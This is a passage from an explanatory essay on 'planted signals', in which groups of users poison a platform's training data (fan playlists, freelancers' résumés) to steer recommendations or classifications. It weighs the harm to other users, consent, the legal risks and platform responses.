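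Putting the song in the same place in every playlist achieved almost nothing. Small groups did best by placing it directly after the least popular song in each playlist. Like a planted signal, this method relies on rarity. Nearly half the songs in the collection occur only once, so a single insertion could be enough to determine what the model recommends after one of them.

When the fans controlled 0.025% of playlists, or about 250, the song's share of recommendations was up to 25 times its share of the training playlists. That was 40 times as many recommendations as an average song with equally few appearances received. The song still reached only about 0.6% of test playlists, because the success rate is the amplification multiplied by the group's size. A group with 2% of playlists, using a strategy that targets popular songs, reached about 20%. Unlike a freelancer, who can put the dash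 in her own résumé whenever she likes, the fans couldn't add anything to a listener's playlist at test time.

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner also measured the effect on others, which most work on planted signals ignores. Even for large groups, the promoted song displaced one that suited the listener in fewer than 15% of cases. Songs of every level of popularity lost recommendations, and no single artist lost nearly as much as the promoted one gained. These results are reassuring about one campaign, but they are little evidence of what would happen if hundreds of artists did the same. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner warn that stars and individuals who control many playlists could also use the method. They saw no sign of such strategies in the Spotify data, which date from 2010 to 2017.

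### When is it an attack?

Hardt and colleagues defend collective action as a response to platforms that use algorithms to profile, rank and discipline gig workers. They cite research linking this control to low pay, isolation and overwork. Vincent and colleagues add that technology companies keep most of the proceeds from data the public supplies.

Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, object to the word "attacker". Security researchers use it for anyone who interferes with a system, but that person may be a protester hiding from facial recognition or an academic checking a dataset for bias. People often have no practical way to opt out. Clearview AI, which collects photographs from the internet to identify faces, required anyone who wanted to opt out to send an image of their government ID.

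The argument applies only partly to planted signals, because a freelancer who acquires a false tag may make it harder for others to find work, while a protester who covers her face does not.

Some of the strongest objections to poisoning come from people sympathetic to data leverage. Vincent and colleagues rate it as the most legally and ethically troublesome of the three methods they compare. They call it inherently deceptive and point out that it affects other users. Someone who lies on a dating site may protect her own privacy, but she also gives other people worse matches. A well-planted signal does less general damage than random false data, since ordinary predictions mostly stay the same. It harms the people who rely on the label when somebody uses the signal.

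Asking the same questions about everyone involved makes the disagreement more specific. The table compares the intruder with the reading glasses, two groups of freelancers and a platform on three such questions.

| Who acts | Did the people affected agree? | Is the resulting label true? | Who bears the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder who impersonates an employee | No | No | The employer and people in the building |
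| Database administrators who want web-development jobs | No | No | Clients and real web developers |
| Web developers whom the classifier overlooks | No | Yes | Rivals who gained from the error |
| A platform whose classifier overlooks them | Formally, by accepting its terms | No | The overlooked web developers and their clients |

Nobody in the first three rows of the table asked the people affected for consent. Freelancers agreed to the platform's rules, which may well forbid false profile information, so members who change their labels could be breaking a promise. How much that promise should count depends on whether they had a realistic alternative. Someone who can find work only through the platform has not consented to its classifier in any strong sense.

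One test is whether the classifier's labels are true. A group can fail it without changing any training labels, for example by teaching the classifier to tag a database administrator as a web developer. Once the signal is public, the group can't control who uses it, so it can't ensure the label is true of them. The method of Bhange and colleagues does better, because each of its patterns pushes an image towards that image's correct label. Platforms sometimes fail the test too. The classifier in the résumé experiment missed about 11% of the skills people had, before anyone interfered with it.

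Planting a signal is easiest to defend when the loss is small and widely spread, as in the playlist simulation, or when it removes an advantage that others had only by mistake. It is hardest to defend when the loss falls on people who have no part in the dispute and no say in the outcome, such as a client who needs working software. A platform that leaves known errors uncorrected also harms outsiders.

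By these tests, the database administrators' campaign looks more like fraud than protest, even if their pay is unfairly low. The overlooked web developers have a good case, though they still act without permission. In the popular-music examples, little-known artists can point out that 80% of the simulated recommendations went to 10% of artists, but a star's fans who crowd public news off a trending list can't claim to be correcting an injustice.

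The law may define an attack differently. Vincent and colleagues regard the legality of poisoning as an open question and note that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against hacking, might apply. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) predicted a narrow reading of the act in machine learning cases. That reading would help members who only upload their own résumés through their own accounts, but it wouldn't protect them from claims of fraud or breach of contract.

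How a platform responds raises the same questions. Albert and colleagues describe an arms race in which protesters wear masks, the state buys software that can identify people despite the masks, the protesters turn to specially patterned clothing and glasses, and the state ends up scanning irises or analysing how people walk. A freelance platform could escalate more mildly, demanding skill tests, then identity documents, then access to people's completed work. Every freelancer would face these demands, including those who had never heard of the dash. Letting people challenge a wrong tag would be less intrusive and would give overlooked web developers what they want without a planted signal, but the platform would still need a way to check everyone else's claims.
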